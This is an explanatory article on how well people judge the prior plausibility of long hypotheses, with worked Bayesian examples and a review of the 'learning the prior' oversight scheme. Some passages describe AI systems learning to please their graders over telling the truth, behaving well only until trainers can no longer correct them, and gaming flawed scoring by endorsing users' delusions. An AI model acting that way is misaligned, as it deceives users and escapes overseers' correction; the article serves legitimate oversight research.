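# How well people can judge the prior plausibility of long explanatory hypotheses

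## What it means to judge a long hypothesis plausible

A long explanatory hypothesis is a body of statements, anywhere from a few pages to a library, that someone puts forward as background for explaining or predicting data. A detailed account of how a disease moves through a city would count, and so would a chemistry textbook. Its prior plausibility is how probable a person judges it to be before taking into account the data it would explain. Scientists make such judgments informally whenever they decide which theory to test, and statisticians try to make them formally. Some proposals for supervising AI systems also have people rate the plausibility of long hypotheses, labeled Z. Nobody has settled whether people can make these judgments well, partly because it takes some work to define what judging well would mean.

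### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose a loaf fails to rise and the baker suspects dead yeast. From experience, the baker puts the chance of a dead packet at 0.1. That is the prior. Dead yeast leaves the dough flat nine times in ten, and live yeast leaves it flat one time in twenty. Those two figures are likelihoods: the probability of the data if a given hypothesis holds. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the baker has counted the data:

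P(dead | flat) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 0.67

Easwaran (2011), in *Bayesianism II*, finds the word "likelihood" confusing, and it does mislead people, because a hypothesis can have a high likelihood without being believable. If gremlins flatten every loaf they visit, then the hypothesis that gremlins visited a flat loaf has a likelihood of 1, which is higher than the likelihood of dead yeast. The gremlin hypothesis is implausible only because its prior is tiny.

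The same calculation is simpler in odds. The prior odds of dead yeast are 1 to 9, and a flat loaf is 18 times as probable with dead yeast as with live, so multiplying gives posterior odds of 2 to 1. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The unit is then the nat, and a difference of one nat is a ratio of about 2.7 to 1. The baker starts at −2.2 nats, gains 2.9 from the evidence and ends at +0.7. A baker whose prior odds are two nats too high therefore ends up with posterior odds two nats too high, even if the likelihoods are accurate.

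### Why more content means a lower prior

The probability that two statements are both true is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, which cannot exceed 1. So adding a statement to a hypothesis cannot raise its probability, and a long hypothesis cannot be more probable than any of its parts. People often judge a combination of statements to be more probable than one of the statements alone, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. But a long hypothesis can be more probable than a short one that isn't part of it. Fifty pages of well-established facts about tides can be far more probable than a single sentence saying that the moon is hollow.

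The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper rejected the idea that science should prefer the more probable of two theories. Probability and informative content vary inversely, and content makes a theory useful for prediction and open to severe tests. "It will rain at some point this year" is nearly certain, but a farmer would much rather have a forecast of twelve millimetres on Tuesday afternoon, even though it is improbable in advance. Someone who picked hypotheses by prior alone would therefore end up with the least informative ones. Bayesians answer that the likelihood can make up for the lower prior: an extra statement that lowers the log prior by one nat is worth adding if it makes the data more than 2.7 times as probable.

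Popper also argued that universal laws have a probability of zero whatever the evidence. *Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)* (2012) shows that this claim, if true, makes Popper's own measure of how well a theory has stood up to testing inapplicable. The claim would also be a problem for anyone comparing sweeping theories by their priors, which must be above zero, however small, because the ratio of zero to zero is undefined.

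People may also use "plausible" to mean something other than "probable". Almost every textbook contains errors, so the probability that every statement in an excellent one is true may be close to zero. A reader who calls it plausible most likely means that it is mostly right. Popper called this quality verisimilitude and tried to define it by comparing the true and false consequences of rival theories. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently showed that this definition cannot rank one false theory above another, because a false theory with more content than its rival has more true consequences but also more false ones. A judge who is asked how probable a hypothesis is and answers that it is mostly right is using a different scale, one that is hard to define.

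### The arithmetic of length

The length of a hypothesis affects its plausibility much more than people intuitively expect. The figures below assume that the statements in a hypothesis are independent. In real documents the statements are related, which changes the numbers.

| Number of statements | All true, if each has probability 0.999 | All true, if each has probability 0.99 | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
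| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | about 2 in 10^44 | 90 |

If a hypothesis contains a thousand statements, misjudging the probability of each by 0.009 changes the probability of the whole hypothesis by a factor of about 8,500, or nine nats. The evidence in the baker's case amounted to less than three nats.

A small experiment in O'Hagan's *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) gives some reason to doubt that people can tell 0.99 from 0.999 by feel. O'Hagan, a statistician, asked people on a training course to imagine driving a taxi to Heathrow. Some first gave a journey time they were 95% confident of beating, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. O'Hagan takes this to mean that people asked for a high level of confidence think only "very likely",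 and would give the same range for 95% as for 99%. He admits that the sample was small. But telling 0.99 from 0.999 requires a finer distinction than his participants had to make, and in a hypothesis of a thousand statements the difference compounds a thousand times.

The total error depends heavily on whether the errors on individual statements share a direction. If a judge errs by about 0.009 nats on each of 1,000 statements, too high on some and too low on others at random, most of the error cancels. The total is then typically 0.009 times the square root of 1,000, which is less than 0.3 nats, or a factor of about 1.3. The nine-nat error arises when the judge errs in the same direction every time, so slight but consistent credulity distorts the judgment of a long hypothesis far more than random errors of the same size.

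### Calibration, discrimination and ranking

Judging plausibility well can involve several abilities, and a person may have one without the others. Merkle and Hartman (2018) separate two of them in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. For example, about 70% of the claims that a calibrated judge puts at 70% turn out true. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones, regardless of how high the probabilities are overall.

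Take a judge who makes five forecasts.

| Claim | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | true | 0.01 |
| B | 0.9 | true | 0.01 |
| C | 0.6 | true | 0.16 |
| D | 0.6 | false | 0.36 |
| E | 0.2 | false | 0.04 |

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average. Here, the three true claims and two false ones make six pairs of one true and one false claim. The true claim has the higher forecast in five pairs, and in the sixth, C ties with D, so the AUC is 5.5/6, or 0.92.

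The Brier score is the average of the squared gaps, here 0.116. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Merkle and Hartman add up the gaps for both answers, "true" and "false", which doubles every figure.) The score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on the claims. Three of the five are true, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is also the score of a judge who says 0.6 every time. Resolution measures how well the judge's forecasts separate true claims from false ones. All of the claims given 0.9 were true, as were half of those given 0.6 and none of those given 0.2. Squaring each group's distance from the overall rate of 0.6 and weighting by group size gives a resolution of 0.14. Calibration error is calculated the same way, but from the distance between each forecast and the rate in its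 own group (0.9 against 1, 0.6 against 0.5, 0.2 against 0), which gives 0.016. The judge's score is uncertainty minus resolution plus calibration error, or 0.24 − 0.14 + 0.016 = 0.116.

If the judge halves every forecast, the order stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.92 and resolution is still 0.14. But calibration error rises to 0.139 and the Brier score to 0.239, only slightly better than answering 0.5 every time. A judge who answers 0.6 to everything has perfect calibration, no discrimination, and a Brier score of 0.24.

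Real forecasters can also rank outcomes well but give inaccurate probabilities. The Stata manual's entry for the *brier* command includes a local pundit's forecasts for 20 basketball games. The pundit had a good AUC of 0.88, but the average forecast was 0.48 when the team won 65% of the time, and the Brier score was an unremarkable 0.18. Computer models can have a similar problem. In 2025, the Center for Open Science (COS) launched a competition in which teams built automated methods for predicting whether published claims would replicate, meaning hold up when someone repeats the study with new data. In the third round, 61% of the claims with the highest scores replicated, compared with 29% of those with the lowest, so the models could clearly distinguish claims that were more likely to replicate from those that were less likely to. Yet only 8 of the 15 teams beat a Brier score of 0.25. COS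 suspects that the teams had anchored on the higher replication rates of earlier rounds, but it warns against drawing strong conclusions from 41 claims.

Ranking two hypotheses against each other is a separate ability. AUC doesn't measure it directly, because AUC needs some claims that turned out true and others that turned out false, and two long hypotheses will probably both contain a false statement even if one is a thousand times as probable as the other. Overrating both hypotheses by the same factor harms calibration but doesn't affect the comparison. This helps only when the hypotheses are about equally long. A judge who overrates each statement by 0.009, as in the table of lengths, will overrate a hypothesis of 2,000 statements by nine nats more than one of 1,000. If the hypotheses differ in how well they fit the data, the judge needs to know the size of the gap in priors, as well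 as the order, to tell whether the gap in likelihoods makes up for it.

### How to get a prior out of a person

The obvious method is to ask people for a number. Statisticians have studied this as prior elicitation since the 1960s, mostly for single quantities. In *Prior knowledge elicitation*, Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) report that most people cannot express what they know as probabilities. People will give figures when asked, but "their answers may be based on very superficial thinking". Irrelevant details of how the questions are asked also change the answers. O'Hagan asked course participants how probable it was that the 2011 census counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and how probable it was that it counted more than 2 million. Those who were asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities for both. He also cites studies in which intervals that should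 have contained the true value 95% of the time contained it perhaps as rarely as 65%, though he adds that researchers may have picked questions with surprising answers.

Eliciting beliefs about many quantities at once is harder still. Mikkola and colleagues stress that inferences depend on how the quantities behave together, so eliciting each one separately is not enough. They also stress that existing methods scale badly. One flexible method could in principle handle more parameters but has been demonstrated for only two. Another needs a table of n(n + 1)/2 entries for n parameters, or about half a million entries for a thousand parameters.

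Another way to measure how strongly a person believes a claim is to ask which bets they would accept, instead of asking for a number. In the simplest version, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who believes a claim to degree 0.75 should be willing to pay up to $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true. Bets can also expose inconsistency. Someone who pays $75 for that ticket and $30 for a matching ticket on the claim being false has spent $105 to receive a certain $100. But a person who hates gambling may refuse a bet on something they firmly believe, so willingness to bet is an imperfect gauge of belief. A long hypothesis adds a practical obstacle, because someone has to check every statement in it to settle the bet.

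In pairwise comparison, a person says which of two hypotheses is more probable, without giving numbers. This ranks the hypotheses but doesn't show how probable each one is. To estimate that, the questioner can ask the person to choose between betting on a hypothesis and entering a lottery with known odds, then adjust the odds until the person has no preference. This is easy when the probability is around one in three. But a hypothesis made of a thousand independent statements, each with a probability of 0.99, has a joint probability of about one in 23,000, and at those odds the person is comparing two things that both feel like "almost certainly not".

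Iterated learning is the most indirect of the four methods, because the person never states a prior. The experimenter shows some data, and the person says what process probably produced them. A computer then generates new data as if that answer were true and shows them on the next trial, and the cycle repeats. Each batch of data gives only incomplete information about the previous answer, so the person also relies on their own expectations, and the influence of the starting data fades over the rounds. The method works only if people sample from their posterior, so someone who gives one explanation a 70% probability must answer with it 70% of the time rather than always. If they do, the chain alternates between drawing a hypothesis from P(h | d) and drawing data from P(d | h). This makes it a Gibbs sampler, and in the long run each hypothesis provably comes up with a frequency equal to its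 prior, P(h).

Yeung and Griffiths (2015), in *Identifying expectations about the strength of causal relationships*, tried this on causal hypotheses with 432 students and online workers. Participants imagined working for a biotechnology company. In each round, they saw how many of 16 DNA fragments exposed to a protein had a particular gene switched on, and how many of 16 unexposed fragments did. They then estimated how many of 100 unexposed fragments would have the gene on, which gives the strength of background causes, and how many of 100 fragments with the gene off would switch it on after exposure, which gives the strength of the protein. Half of the participants instead judged proteins that switch genes off. The computer used the two estimates to generate the next batch of data. Each person worked through four chains of 12 rounds, and the chains began from different combinations of weak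 and strong causes.

Estimates for the protein settled by the third round. At the end they averaged 81 out of 100 in chains that had begun with a weak protein and 79 in chains that had begun with a strong one, so people evidently expect the candidate cause in such a problem to be strong. This contradicted an earlier theory that people expect one strong cause and one weak one. The background estimates had not settled by round 12, when they still averaged 40 in one set of chains and 59 in the other. A simulation suggested that settling would take about 30 rounds, or 120 trials per person, which Yeung and Griffiths thought too tedious to be practical. *Estimating human priors on causal strength* (Yeung and Griffiths, 2011), a smaller first version of the study, had shown the same pattern after ten rounds.

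So the method can recover expectations that people could not have put into words. But it took 48 trials for a hypothesis consisting of two numbers, and one of them still had not settled. The experiment estimated people's prior but did not test whether real proteins are as powerful as people expect.

### Why there are only proxies

No study directly checks whether people judge the prior plausibility of long hypotheses well, because there is no true value to compare their judgments with. This is partly because philosophers disagree about which priors are acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians permit any prior that is internally consistent. Objective Bayesians add requirements, such as spreading belief evenly when there is no reason to do otherwise, but they have long disagreed about that rule. Neither approach provides a known correct prior for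 a two-hundred-page theory.

One could try to get around this by testing calibration, which would involve collecting many long hypotheses, having people rate them, and counting how many prove true. If each hypothesis has a probability of 0.00004, one would have to check about 23,000 of them, statement by statement, to find one that is entirely correct, on average.

When elicitation researchers ask people to estimate a quantity that can't be checked, they also ask similar questions with known answers, called seed variables, and assume that performance on these carries over to the target. The existing research relevant to long hypotheses can be used in the same way, and how much we can conclude from it depends on how closely the tasks it studied resemble judging a long hypothesis.

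In replication forecasts, judges look at a published finding and state the probability that a repeat of the study will succeed. Once the outcome is known, researchers can compute Brier scores and AUCs for the forecasts. But the claim is usually only a sentence long, and judges often see the original evidence, including the sample size. When they do, the probability they give is closer to a posterior for a short claim than to a prior for a long one.

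In result forecasts, judges read a study's design and predict what it will find. This is closer to judging prior plausibility because the judges haven't seen the result. But the predictions are short and describe only the expected data, whereas a long hypothesis is meant to explain why the data look that way.

Agreement among reviewers is the proxy that uses documents of the right length, since reviewers read whole papers and grant proposals. Researchers measure it as inter-rater reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the document rather than the rater. But reviewers usually rate quality or importance rather than probability, and they normally see the evidence as well. Reviewers who share a bias can also agree and be wrong. Disagreement is more informative because it sets a minimum on the error. If two people with the same background knowledge give the same document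 log probabilities that differ by nine nats, at least one of them is off by 4.5 nats or more, whatever figure is right for both.

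## Oversight schemes that ask people for a prior

Developers train AI systems largely on questions that people can answer, but they also want reliable answers to questions that people can't. In 2020 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that systems trained this way may go wrong on the harder questions, and proposed a remedy in which people rate the plausibility of long hypotheses. The remedy is called learning the prior, or imitative generalisation. Christiano worked on it at OpenAI with Beth Barnes, whose *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021) explains a simplified version with a worked example.

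### Why a network's own prior is a problem

A neural network computes its answers using numbers called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the answers match a set of labeled examples. Usually many settings of the weights match the examples equally well but give different answers on new inputs. The setting that training reaches depends on the network's design and the training procedure, which together act as an implicit prior. Nobody chose this prior for its plausibility, and in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about risks from AI, Barnes said there is no particular reason to think it is a good one.

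Suppose people train a network to answer medical questions by marking its answers. It could learn to give the true answer or whatever answer the markers would approve of. As long as the markers can tell right from wrong, both rules produce the same answers and get the same marks. The answers differ on questions beyond the markers' knowledge, where people most need the network. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) summarises Christiano's reason for expecting the network to learn to please the markers. That rule involves only things that people can check, so it may be simpler, and training tends to settle on simple rules. Christiano also had a more speculative worry that a network might learn to pursue some unrelated goal and give good answers only while its trainers could still correct it.

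Nobody can read a billion training examples, so imitative generalisation aims to approximate what a person would believe if they had absorbed them all. Such a person would apply the lessons of the data to new questions in a human way. People supply the prior and judge the examples one at a time, and machines combine those judgments across all the data.

### The steps of the scheme

The training set consists of cases with known labels. The new cases have no labels, and they may look different from the training set. Z is background information that helps a person to label a case, such as a field guide. The scheme looks for the Z with the highest value of

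log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

where x is a training example, y is its correct label, and the sum runs over the whole training set. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, without a constant that is the same for every Z. Adding up the examples separately assumes that, for someone who accepts Z, the label of one example gives no further information about the label of another.

The process has five steps:

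1. People judge how plausible various candidate Zs are. Barnes thinks it unreasonable to ask them for a probability, so they compare two Zs at a time and pick the more plausible one.
2. People look at a training example together with a Z, assume that the Z is true, and judge how probable each possible label is.
3. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgment, because the search needs far more of them than people could provide.
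4. A search looks for the Z with the highest total. As it moves on to new kinds of Z, people judge some of those too and the networks train again, so that they don't have to guess about Zs unlike any that people have seen.
5. People use the winning Z to label a random sample of the new cases. A final network learns to imitate those labels and handles the rest.

The comparisons in step 1 give only the order of two priors, and the formula also needs the size of the gap. The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is to use how often people choose one item over another. If 73% of them choose A over B, A's score is one nat higher. But that percentage measures how much people agree, which can differ greatly from how much more probable A is. If A is three times as probable as B and everyone can see it, everyone will choose A, and the estimated gap will be far larger than the correct 1.1 nats.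 If A is a million times as probable for a reason that half of the people miss, that half will guess, and 75% of people will choose A overall. The estimated gap will then be 1.1 nats when it should be nearly 14.

Step 5 is meant to provide the safety benefit. The final network learns from a random sample of the same cases it will later label, so it never has to generalize to unfamiliar ones. Barnes says this leaves only rare failures to worry about, rather than misleading answers to every question people can't check. But *Notes on Learning the Prior* warns that a network with goals of its own might keep track of the date, or notice that its trainers can no longer modify it, and behave differently from then on.

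In Christiano's fuller version, Z is a spread of beliefs instead of a list of flat assertions. Suppose a person initially thinks a husky is equally likely to weigh anything from 5 to 55 kg. A Z that puts the weight between 20 and 25 kg narrows the range tenfold, which carries a penalty of log 10, or 2.3 nats. Narrowing it only to between 15 and 40 kg carries a penalty of 0.7 nats. This penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, replaces the prior rating, and Barnes notes that the search is then equivalent to a correct Bayesian update on all of the data. Using a spread of beliefs also makes long hypotheses less improbable, since a hedged statement is penalized less than a precise one. But the judge must now say how far Z departs from what they would otherwise have believed, which is a less familiar question than whether Z is true.

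### The husky example

Barnes illustrates the scheme with people who have to label photos of dogs by breed. They know what dogs are but not what the breeds look like, so Z is a set of written instructions. Every husky in the training set happens to be on snow, while some of the new photos show huskies on grass. One candidate Z describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. Another is the instruction to answer "husky" if there are a lot of white pixels in the bottom half of the photo.

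Barnes gives no figures, but suppose the training set has 100 photos, 20 of huskies on snow and 80 of other dogs on other ground. Suppose also that with either set of instructions, people give the correct answer ("husky" or "not husky") a probability of 0.95 on every photo. Each photo then contributes log 0.95, or −0.051 nats. Finally, suppose people give the wolf description a prior of 0.01 and the white-pixel rule 0.0001.

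| | Wolf-like dog | White pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Log prior | −4.6 | −9.2 |
| Fit to 100 training photos | −5.1 | −5.1 |
| Total | −9.7 | −14.3 |
| Probability of "husky" for a husky on grass | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The wolf description wins by 4.6 nats, entirely because of the prior. If people swapped the two priors, the white-pixel rule would win by the same margin, and people using it would reject nearly every husky on grass. Another 10,000 training photos of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would add the same amount to both totals. But two training photos of huskies on grass would correct the error, because each would favor the wolf description by log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9 nats.

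People can get this ranking right without knowing any breeds. They only need to know that a breed's name refers to the dog rather than the ground under it. Sanghyeon Seo, commenting on Barnes's post, gave an equally easy case. An army of 50 beats an army of 5, and an army of 150 beats an army of 15. Three rules fit these results: the larger army wins, an even number of soldiers beats an odd number, or an army wins when it is exactly ten times the size of the other. Only the first rule predicts who wins when 50 soldiers meet 10, and people can see that it is the best of the three without military training. In both examples the bad hypotheses are absurd and one sentence long, which makes them much easier to spot than a bad assumption on page 140 of a technical manual would be.

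### How much error the scheme tolerates

Let A be the better hypothesis and B its rival, and compare the prior that a person gives each of them with the one the same person would give after unlimited careful thought. A still wins if

(overrating of B) − (overrating of A) < (A's lead in considered log prior) + (A's lead in log-likelihood)

with everything in nats. If the considered priors are equal, the tolerance is simply A's lead on the data, which is its average gain per example times the number of examples.

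| Training examples | Tolerance if A gains 0.001 nats on each | Tolerance if A gains 0.01 nats on each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 nats (a factor of 1.1) | 1 nat (2.7) |
| 1,000 | 1 nat (2.7) | 10 nats (22,000) |
| 10,000 | 10 nats (22,000) | 100 nats (3 × 10^43) |

A gain of 0.01 nats per example is small, about the difference between giving the correct label a probability of 0.909 and 0.900. Over 1,000 examples, though, it makes up for a prior misjudged by a factor of about 22,000. Someone who judges A perfectly but overrates each of B's 1,000 statements by 0.009 nats is off by nine nats, which 1,000 examples would barely offset. If B had 10,000 statements, the error would be 90 nats and offsetting it would take more than 9,000 examples. This assumes that each example is independent evidence. If the 1,000 photos are ten shots each of 100 dogs, the true gain may be closer to one nat than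 to ten.

When two hypotheses fit the training set equally well, more data of the same kind doesn't allow for larger errors in the judge's prior, and the judge has to at least rank the two correctly. Christiano's original worry was about this situation, in which telling the truth and pleasing the markers lead to the same answers on every question the markers can check.

The data can even favor the wrong hypothesis. Barnes told AXRP that if the training labels contain mistakes, a system that reasons about how people produced the labels will predict those mistakes, and an honest model of the world won't. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 yes-or-no labels are wrong, and that each system gives a probability of 0.95 to the answer it favors. The honest model's log-likelihood is then lower by 2.9 nats for each wrong label, or 29 nats in total. To offset this, people would have to judge the honest model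 about six trillion times as plausible as its rival before seeing the labels.

Barnes also raised a hypothesis that consists of a single instruction, to copy the output of a big neural network. It fits the training set extremely well, but accepting it means trusting a black box. If it gains 0.01 nats over readable instructions on each of a million examples, it leads by 10,000 nats, and a judge who gives it a prior of one in a million subtracts only 14. Barnes hopes that people could turn whatever structure the network has found into a readable hypothesis, which would fit about as well and win because of its higher prior. A large training set therefore outweighs people's judgments of plausibility, whether good or bad, except among hypotheses that fit almost equally well.

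### What Z might look like

At its smallest, Z is a few pages of text containing some explicit forecasting models, the main background assumptions and guesses at various quantities. One person can read it all and judge whether each statement is believable and whether the statements fit together. Some of it may still be hard to rate. Barnes expects Z to include constants and rules of thumb that fit the data but have no explanation behind them. For instance, Z might include a rule that reasoning from the conservation of energy works better than adding up forces for a certain kind of physics problem. Someone who hasn't tried many such problems has little basis for judging that rule.

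People given only a few pages would probably not outperform a network that had learned from the whole training set, so Christiano suggested that Z could be a whole library. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to letting someone consult Wikipedia for a few hours before answering each question, and points out that using such a Z is much easier than rating it. A person labeling one photo needs only the pages about similar dogs, but a person rating the library has to take account of every page, because a single statement that is certainly false makes the probability of the whole library zero. People would need help from AI systems to do this, either by splitting up the task or by listening to two systems argue about it.

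A library could also be too long to write out, so Christiano considered having a network produce any part of it on request. About a year later he had largely given up on this idea and expected Z would need to have a structure similar to that of the ordinary network it was competing with. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, came to a similar view in 2022.

Barnes describes a version in which Z is a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The search adjusts the weights and the notes together. An annotated network can be easier to use than plain text. For example, a blind person labeling the photos from written instructions alone would have to go through each image pixel by pixel, doing arithmetic to find the edges. The task would be manageable if they could rely on a network's detectors for floppy ears, tails and fluffy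 coats.

Judging this kind of Z means deciding whether the network's connections make sense in light of the notes. If the husky detector responds to a snow detector and ignores ears, tail and coat, something is wrong. People can catch some false notes using the training data. If a detector labeled "pointy ear" actually detects boats, people who rely on that note will mislabel the dogs. But a snow detector with the note "husky" performs perfectly on the training photos, so only a person's sense of plausibility can rule it out. Nobody yet knows what kind of notes would let a person understand a large network well enough to do this.

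### Later work on readable hypotheses

Barnes called imitative generalisation "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and told AXRP three months later that the researchers did not have "anything in mind here that actually seems like it would work". Nobody appears to have run the full scheme with people rating long hypotheses since then. Researchers have built some of the pieces, mostly using language models in place of human judges.

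The search for hypotheses is the most developed part of these schemes. In *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, Zhang, Lian and Li (2026) had a language model write candidate rules in plain English, apply them to data and revise them, keeping several candidates at once. In one task, the model had to discover that a number is labelled 1 when its digits add up to an even number. A version of the system that gives more weight to candidates that fit better reached 100% accuracy in every run, while an unweighted vote among five separately trained single rules averaged 67.2%.

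But the system never scores the prior. Calculating the probability that a language model assigns to a whole hypothesis is impractical, so the prior has an effect only through the kinds of rules the model tends to write. Another version of the system compares each revision with the rule it would replace. It always accepts a revision that fits at least as well and sometimes accepts one that fits worse. Given the husky photos, this version would accept any proposal to replace the wolf description with the white-pixel rule, because the two fit equally well.

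Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, do score the prior, but by length. Each hypothesis is a description in English paired with a short computer program, and shorter descriptions get higher priors. They built the system to model how people learn. Limited to five proposals, it predicted which of 250 rules for transforming lists people would find hard, and did so more accurately than an earlier model that searched through up to 500,000 programs. In the husky example, however, length is a poor substitute for plausibility, because "If the bottom half is mostly white, it's a husky" is shorter than the description of a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf.

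The same study gives some reason not to leave the updating to people. It models an earlier experiment in which people saw numbers one at a time and guessed which others belonged with them. Those who saw 30, 31 and 33 first stuck with numbers around 30, even after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39. Those who saw the same seven numbers with 31 near the end settled on multiples of three. Imitative generalisation avoids this order effect because the sum it computes is the same in any order.

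*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026) tested whether a system could store what it learns as text instead of in its weights. One language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions to earn a higher score, in three settings with deliberately flawed scoring rules. In one, the model scored well by agreeing with users' delusions, but only if those users trusted AI uncritically. The resulting instructions described this strategy in plain English, and deleting that description stopped the behavior. In two of the three settings, though, no set of instructions scored as well as ordinary training, which fits Barnes's concern that text may not hold everything a network can learn.

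A language model did the deleting in this study, but Biddulph and colleagues think a person could do it, since each run produces just one set of instructions to read. The model sometimes left in lines that looked harmless but weren't. For example, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which mentions neither delusions nor agreement, tended to make the system support users' delusions with pseudoscience. A person judging such a line by its wording alone could easily make the same mistake.

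*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) is also relevant to annotated networks. It describes networks built from named units that a person can read as simple logical operations. The units stay readable only if training encourages it, and a penalty meant to turn them into decisive detectors can backfire.

### Other oversight that relies on plausibility

Few methods require people to give a prior as explicitly as imitative generalisation does, but several depend on similar judgments. Some developers monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers, looking for signs that it is exploiting a flaw in its scoring. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, has proposed "microscope AI", in which people examine what a trained network has learned and use that knowledge themselves without running the network. They would have to judge whether an account of what the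 network has learned is believable, much as they would with an annotated Z.

Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, asked Barnes how imitative generalisation differs from training a system to predict the future and explain itself, with a penalty for explanations that sound suspicious. Barnes replied that such an explanation need not match the reasoning that produced the prediction. A system could give a sensible account of huskies while relying on the snow. In imitative generalisation, people make the predictions themselves using Z, so a Z that sounds good but doesn't help them will score badly.

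People who review AI-written research face a similar difficulty when they can't repeat the experiments. They can check whether the argument is coherent and whether the conclusions are believable given what they already know, but a paper can pass both checks and still be wrong. They have the same problem when choosing which of an AI system's research proposals to pursue, because there are no results yet.

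## Three positions on whether people can supply a usable prior

Christiano's proposal assumed, at least at first, that people can supply a reasonable prior. Christiano wrote that researchers studying how to search for Z could treat the person as an oracle for the prior and deal with human error afterwards. Richard Ngo questioned this assumption in a comment on Barnes's 2021 explanation, and Barnes replied. Their short exchange contains the main arguments for and against relying on people. A third view, decades older, is that a formula should measure plausibility instead, or at least be used to check human judgments.

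### The case for relying on people

Barnes agreed with Ngo that people are not always good at assigning priors, but argued that nobody has a better alternative. Every method of choosing between hypotheses that fit the data equally well involves some prior, so anyone who rejects the human one has to accept another, in practice the one built into a neural network. The safety researcher Rohin Shah called the network's prior "significantly worse than human priors" in an Alignment Newsletter summary of Christiano's proposal. If someone with good AI assistance concludes that the network's prior is better than their own, they can adopt it. Barnes therefore thinks that the assisted person's prior is, in theory, the best one available.

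This argument works only if people know when to defer. Suppose the network's prior picks the more probable of two hypotheses 80% of the time, and a person's own prior does so 60% of the time. Someone who always defers will be right 80% of the time. Someone who uses their own prior instead in half of the cases, chosen at random, will be right only 70% of the time. So to benefit from the option, people must be able to tell good priors from bad ones, which is closely related to the ability in doubt, judging prior plausibility.

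Barnes told AXRP that two AI systems could debate the prior of a hypothesis too long for anyone to read. One system might point to a passage and explain why it is unreasonable and should lower the prior, and a person would then judge that passage. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Geoffrey Irving thinks people already do something similar without AI when they support their overall opinion of a book with arguments that each involve only a few statements.

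Christiano also argued that asking people for a prior demands only slightly more than asking them for answers. A doctor deciding whether a rash is measles must consider how common measles is. Similarly, people who use AI assistance to answer hard questions already need sound priors to answer correctly. If their priors are hopeless, their answers will be too, and oversight schemes that never ask for a prior will fail along with imitative generalisation. However, Christiano admitted that rating the whole of Z is a particularly challenging case.

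People don't have to produce absolute probabilities either. Christiano suggested that they might find it easier to say how many times more probable one Z is than another. Barnes thought they could just say whether a change to Z makes it more or less plausible, or demonstrate changes that make it more plausible, so that a network could learn to imitate them. When the change is to add a statement s, the effect on the log prior is

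log P(Z and s) − log P(Z) = log P(s | Z)

The right-hand side is the log probability of a single statement for someone who accepts the rest of Z. Estimating it seems feasible for an ordinary editor, and far easier than estimating the probability of the whole library.

Finally, scientists already depend on judgments like these. Barnes pointed out that infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and that people prefer the simple and elegant ones. An astronomer who fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions could draw another curve through the same positions that veers off afterward. Both curves fit every observation so far, but no astronomer would take the second seriously. If scientists' sense of plausibility were worthless, they would have spent much of their time testing curves like it.

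### Ngo's objection and Barnes's replies

Ngo thought of Z as a guide to reasoning about the future, and noticed that only the human prior stops it from filling up with specific claims about the world. Ngo considered this a weak barrier because people are very bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements, which Ngo saw as the main reason we need science. People have often misjudged claims that fit in one sentence. For centuries, educated people thought it obvious that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. Experts have made similar mistakes in their own fields. Most geologists in the 1920s dismissed the idea that continents move, and most doctors in the early 1980s thought it absurd that bacteria could cause stomach ulcers.

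Ngo also objected to Z's size. Z would combine many big claims, and Ngo had no idea how to assign a prior to such a combination, even in theory. No one could calculate the prior by breaking Z into smaller and smaller parts, because the parts might interact in arbitrarily complicated ways.

Barnes answered the objection that people are bad at judging priors by arguing that nothing better is available. This may well be right, but the best available prior may still not be good enough. Someone could therefore accept Barnes's argument and still conclude that nobody should rely on answers obtained this way.

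On science, Barnes replied that scientists collect data and measure likelihoods, which doesn't change the prior, and that they still need a prior to choose among the theories that fit. This is a fair description of Bayes' rule, but it doesn't resolve Ngo's worry. Scientists can succeed with a poor prior because new data eventually outweigh it. For example, geologists accepted continental drift in the 1960s, after they had studied the sea floor. But in the husky example, more photos of the same kind would never outweigh a preference for the white-pixel rule.

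Barnes had less to say about combining many claims. The person would have AI assistance and would only need to say whether a change makes the prior better or worse. Barnes wasn't sure how much of an obstacle the problem would be in practice, or what Christiano thought about it.

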